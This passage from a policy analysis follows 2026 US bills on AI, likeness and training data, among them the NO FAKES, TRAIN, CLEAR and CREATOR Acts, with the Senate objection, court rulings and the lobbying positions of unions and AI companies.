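| SAG-AFTRA | No | Yes |
| Recording Academy | No | Yes |
| American Federation of Musicians | No | Yes |
| Any players association | No | No |

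The April list ends with "and more", so a "No" in the middle column means only that Blackburn's office didn't name the organisation. Even so, the entries largely match each group's interests. The Copyright Alliance "especially" applauded the provisions on training. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members rarely own the films they appear in, backed the bill about voices and faces. SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy also cared about training, since Giella lists both as supporters of the TRAIN Act, the separate bill on subpoenas.

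The coalition's absence from the April list is odd, because the draft contained the rule on training that its January advertisements seemed to call for. The rest of the draft may explain the absence. It would replace a "patchwork" of state laws with one federal rulebook and require audits of AI systems for bias against conservatives. An alliance that includes the AFL-CIO would have had trouble endorsing those provisions to get the training rule.

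The RIAA overstated the law in its statement of support, claiming that courts "have made clear" that training requires a licence. As of April 2026, no appeals court had ruled on the question, and the two California judges who had considered generative models had found the training itself transformative.

Blackburn's proposal was still a discussion draft on 26 November, according to Giella.

### The revised NO FAKES Act

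The coalition's likeness bill got further. Its sponsors introduced a new version on 20 May, the fourth since 2023, with three main changes.

The most important change was a counter-notice procedure, so an uploader would no longer have to sue to get a genuine video restored. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the bill penalizes abuse of the procedure and treats failure to consider certain points in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. This may discourage people from contesting removals lightly, but it may also deter an uploader who is in the right and can't afford a lawyer.

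The bill now also exempts nonprofit libraries and archives, and accredited nonprofit educational institutions, when they aren't seeking a commercial advantage. A university could therefore keep a collection of deepfakes for research on detecting them. A company doing the same research for profit would have to rely on the bill's other exceptions.

The remaining change was a set of technical fixes for music streaming services. Spotify and the Digital Media Association, the streaming companies' trade group, praised the revision but said there was still work to do. Neither is among the 37 organisations that Senator Marsha Blackburn listed as endorsers.

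That list includes OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM. Amazon and Adobe, which the coalition had named as supporters of the 2025 version, are missing, possibly only because nobody asked them again. Moiya McTier endorsed the bill for the coalition, saying it "stands ready for passage". Other members were more guarded. David Israelite of the music publishers' association called the bill essential but also wanted protection against unlicensed training, and the musicians' union called it a first step.

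Representative María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026) announced a matching bill in the House.

On 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). No earlier version had reached that stage.

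Although the vote was unanimous, three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns about free speech, and the Democrat Alex Padilla spoke about the obligations on websites, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Nine days before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged people to oppose the bill. The group's *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) argued that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the privacy harms that replicas cause.

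### Ted Cruz's objection

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected.

Senator Ted Cruz argued that the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion, or the AI-generated pictures and videos that President Trump posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's account. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

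Although the bill's exceptions protect satire and parody, Cruz's worry about satire is stronger when one considers how websites will behave. A moderator who receives a complaint about a realistic fake video of a senator has to decide quickly whether it is parody. The company may owe up to $750,000 if the moderator wrongly leaves the video up, but loses only one video if the moderator wrongly removes it. Many websites will therefore remove doubtful material, and the new counter-notice helps only uploaders who use it.

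But free speech was probably only part of the reason. Blackburn and Cruz had been at odds since she abandoned their compromise on state AI laws in 2025. In the summer of 2026, senators had also failed to agree on a larger package combining the NO FAKES Act with preemption and rules on children's online safety. According to Raw Story, Cruz had told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

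Preemption remained possible, however. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The coalition's likeness bill therefore risked being traded for a limit on state laws, even though many coalition members opposed such a limit.

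After one objection, Senate leaders can still schedule ordinary debate and a vote on a bill, but that takes days of floor time, and supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. If the bill didn't pass before the session closed in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and, most likely, take it back through committee.

### No players' union among the endorsers

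No players association was among the 37 endorsers in May or on Salazar's shorter list. The AFL-CIO, which by then included the football, baseball and hockey unions, did endorse the bill, but its statement described its affiliates as representing "artists across different media" and didn't mention athletes.

None of the three players' unions seems to have said publicly what it thought of the bill's 2026 text. They may have left the matter to the federation. They may also have had reservations, because the bill would preempt future state laws on replicas. The baseball union's company had told the government in 2024 that states should remain free to offer more protection. The Independent Film & Television Alliance, a trade association for producers and distributors, praised the same preemption clause as a reason to support the bill.

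A quarterback would still gain a good deal from it, because he could demand the removal of a fake advertisement anywhere in the country, even in states that give him no right of publicity. His union would gain less, since the union already sells his likeness to the companies most willing to pay.

### Bills about training data and style

In January 2026 Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced the TRAIN Act in the House for the first time. In Dean's *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, McTier supported the bill for the coalition, saying that transparency was "a key tenet" of the group's principles. The bill had sponsors from both parties in both houses, but in late November Giella still described it as proposed legislation.

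In February Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, which would require AI developers to report on the works in their training sets without a subpoena. IATSE, the stage and film crews' union and a coalition member, supported the bill in a statement published by Schiff (2026), saying that unlicensed use of creative work threatened its members' health care and pensions. The Copyright Alliance also welcomed the bill, arguing that good records help AI developers too, because they need them to settle questions about fair use and licence terms.

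Neither bill would decide whether training requires a licence, so both are easier to reconcile with the White House framework than Blackburn's draft. Two other Senate bills that Giella mentions, the COPIED Media Act and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would make developers liable for training on at least some copyrighted material.

On 3 June Representative Yvette D. Clarke and two colleagues introduced a separate proposal, the CREATOR Act, to protect artistic style. Copyright doesn't protect style, so an illustrator normally can't stop a company from using an AI image that looks like her work unless it copies a particular picture of hers. The bill would give visual artists a right against unauthorised commercial use of AI works that imitate their distinctive styles, according to Net Influencer's *Bipartisan Bill Would Grant Artists Federal Protection Against AI Style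 Impersonation*.

The Graphic Artists Guild, a founding member of the coalition, supported the CREATOR Act, but no committee had scheduled the bill when Net Influencer reported on it. If it passed, a court would have to decide when a style is distinctive, which would be difficult because artists have always borrowed from one another. Most photographers who shoot weddings or school portraits would probably get nothing from the bill.

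### The courts and the Justice Department

With Congress inactive, the best news for copyright owners was the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence on 29 September. However, judges hearing cases about chatbots and song generators can decide that the facts differ too much for the ruling to apply.

That same month the Justice Department filed a brief in New York supporting OpenAI, which the Authors Guild is suing there. Giella reports that the department said the United States had a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. In March the White House had said that courts should resolve the question. The brief is strictly consistent with that, because it asks a judge, not Congress, to decide. But the administration was no longer neutral and had sided against the coalition.

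The brief doesn't bind the judge, but it may still influence the decision, particularly if the department argues that licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones, a claim that judges aren't well placed to check.

In November the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, concluded that existing legal doctrines were governing generative AI in the absence of copyright legislation written for it. Giella's list of choices for the next Congress includes a compulsory licence and an opt-out system. The coalition would dislike both, because they fall short of the permission and negotiated price that its principles call for. A new law on training could therefore leave its members worse off than no new law and a few favourable court rulings.

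### Why AI companies backed one aim and resisted the other

OpenAI could endorse the NO FAKES Act in May and fight the Authors Guild in court in September because it had very different amounts of money at stake in the two issues.

The likeness bill would mostly spare websites that remove fakes promptly, and the makers of general-purpose models, from liability. It would also set one national rule for replicas in films and songs in place of new state laws. Without the bill, a website such as YouTube could face a growing number of state laws like Tennessee's. The RIAA itself promoted these benefits, saying the bill would reduce litigation.

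A duty to license training data would fall on the developer and would apply to nearly everything it copies. At one cent each, a licence for the roughly five billion images in LAION-5B would cost:

5,000,000,000 × $0.01 = $50 million

A large AI company could afford a cent per picture, which would bring a photographer with 100,000 pictures only $1,000. Finding and contracting with millions of owners would cost more, and many of them would want more than a cent or would refuse. A general ruling that unlicensed training is infringement would also expose companies to claims over models they have already built. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which concerned only pirated books, gives some idea of how much they might have to pay.

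The companies' support for likeness rights is probably sincere, and it requires little of them. Fake endorsements and sexual deepfakes damage their reputations, and few of their legitimate customers need to imitate a real person without permission. By contrast, every customer uses a model that the developer trained on other people's work. The CREATOR Act drew similar support from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, even though it would create a new right. The act would regulate the commercial use of certain outputs, which developers can accept more easily than having to pay for the work they train on.

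The coalition's progress on protecting artists' likenesses doesn't bring it much closer to its aim on AI training. Technology companies that lobby alongside the RIAA for the NO FAKES Act have made no concession on fair use, and they can point to their support for the bill as evidence that they respect artists.

### What members did after the advertisements

After the January launch, the coalition mostly endorsed bills. There is no sign that it ran another advertising campaign or organised another joint letter before December 2026, or that its membership changed much. Its individual members were more active, and sometimes worked against each other.

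The American Federation of Musicians opened its Human Made Human Paid campaign in October, shortly before contract talks with Universal, Warner, Sony and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November. The union was already suing Universal and Warner. It says the contract covers all major-label recordings in the United States and Canada.

According to The Trichordist's report on the American Federation of Musicians, the union's demands stem from a disagreement over whether a label that owns a recording may license the performance in it without asking the performer.

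Even if the NO FAKES Act passed, it would give no claim to a drummer whose 500 recordings helped train a song generator. The bill protects a singer's voice, but the sound of someone playing the drums is neither a voice nor a visual likeness. The drummer's prospects therefore depend on what the union can get from the labels.
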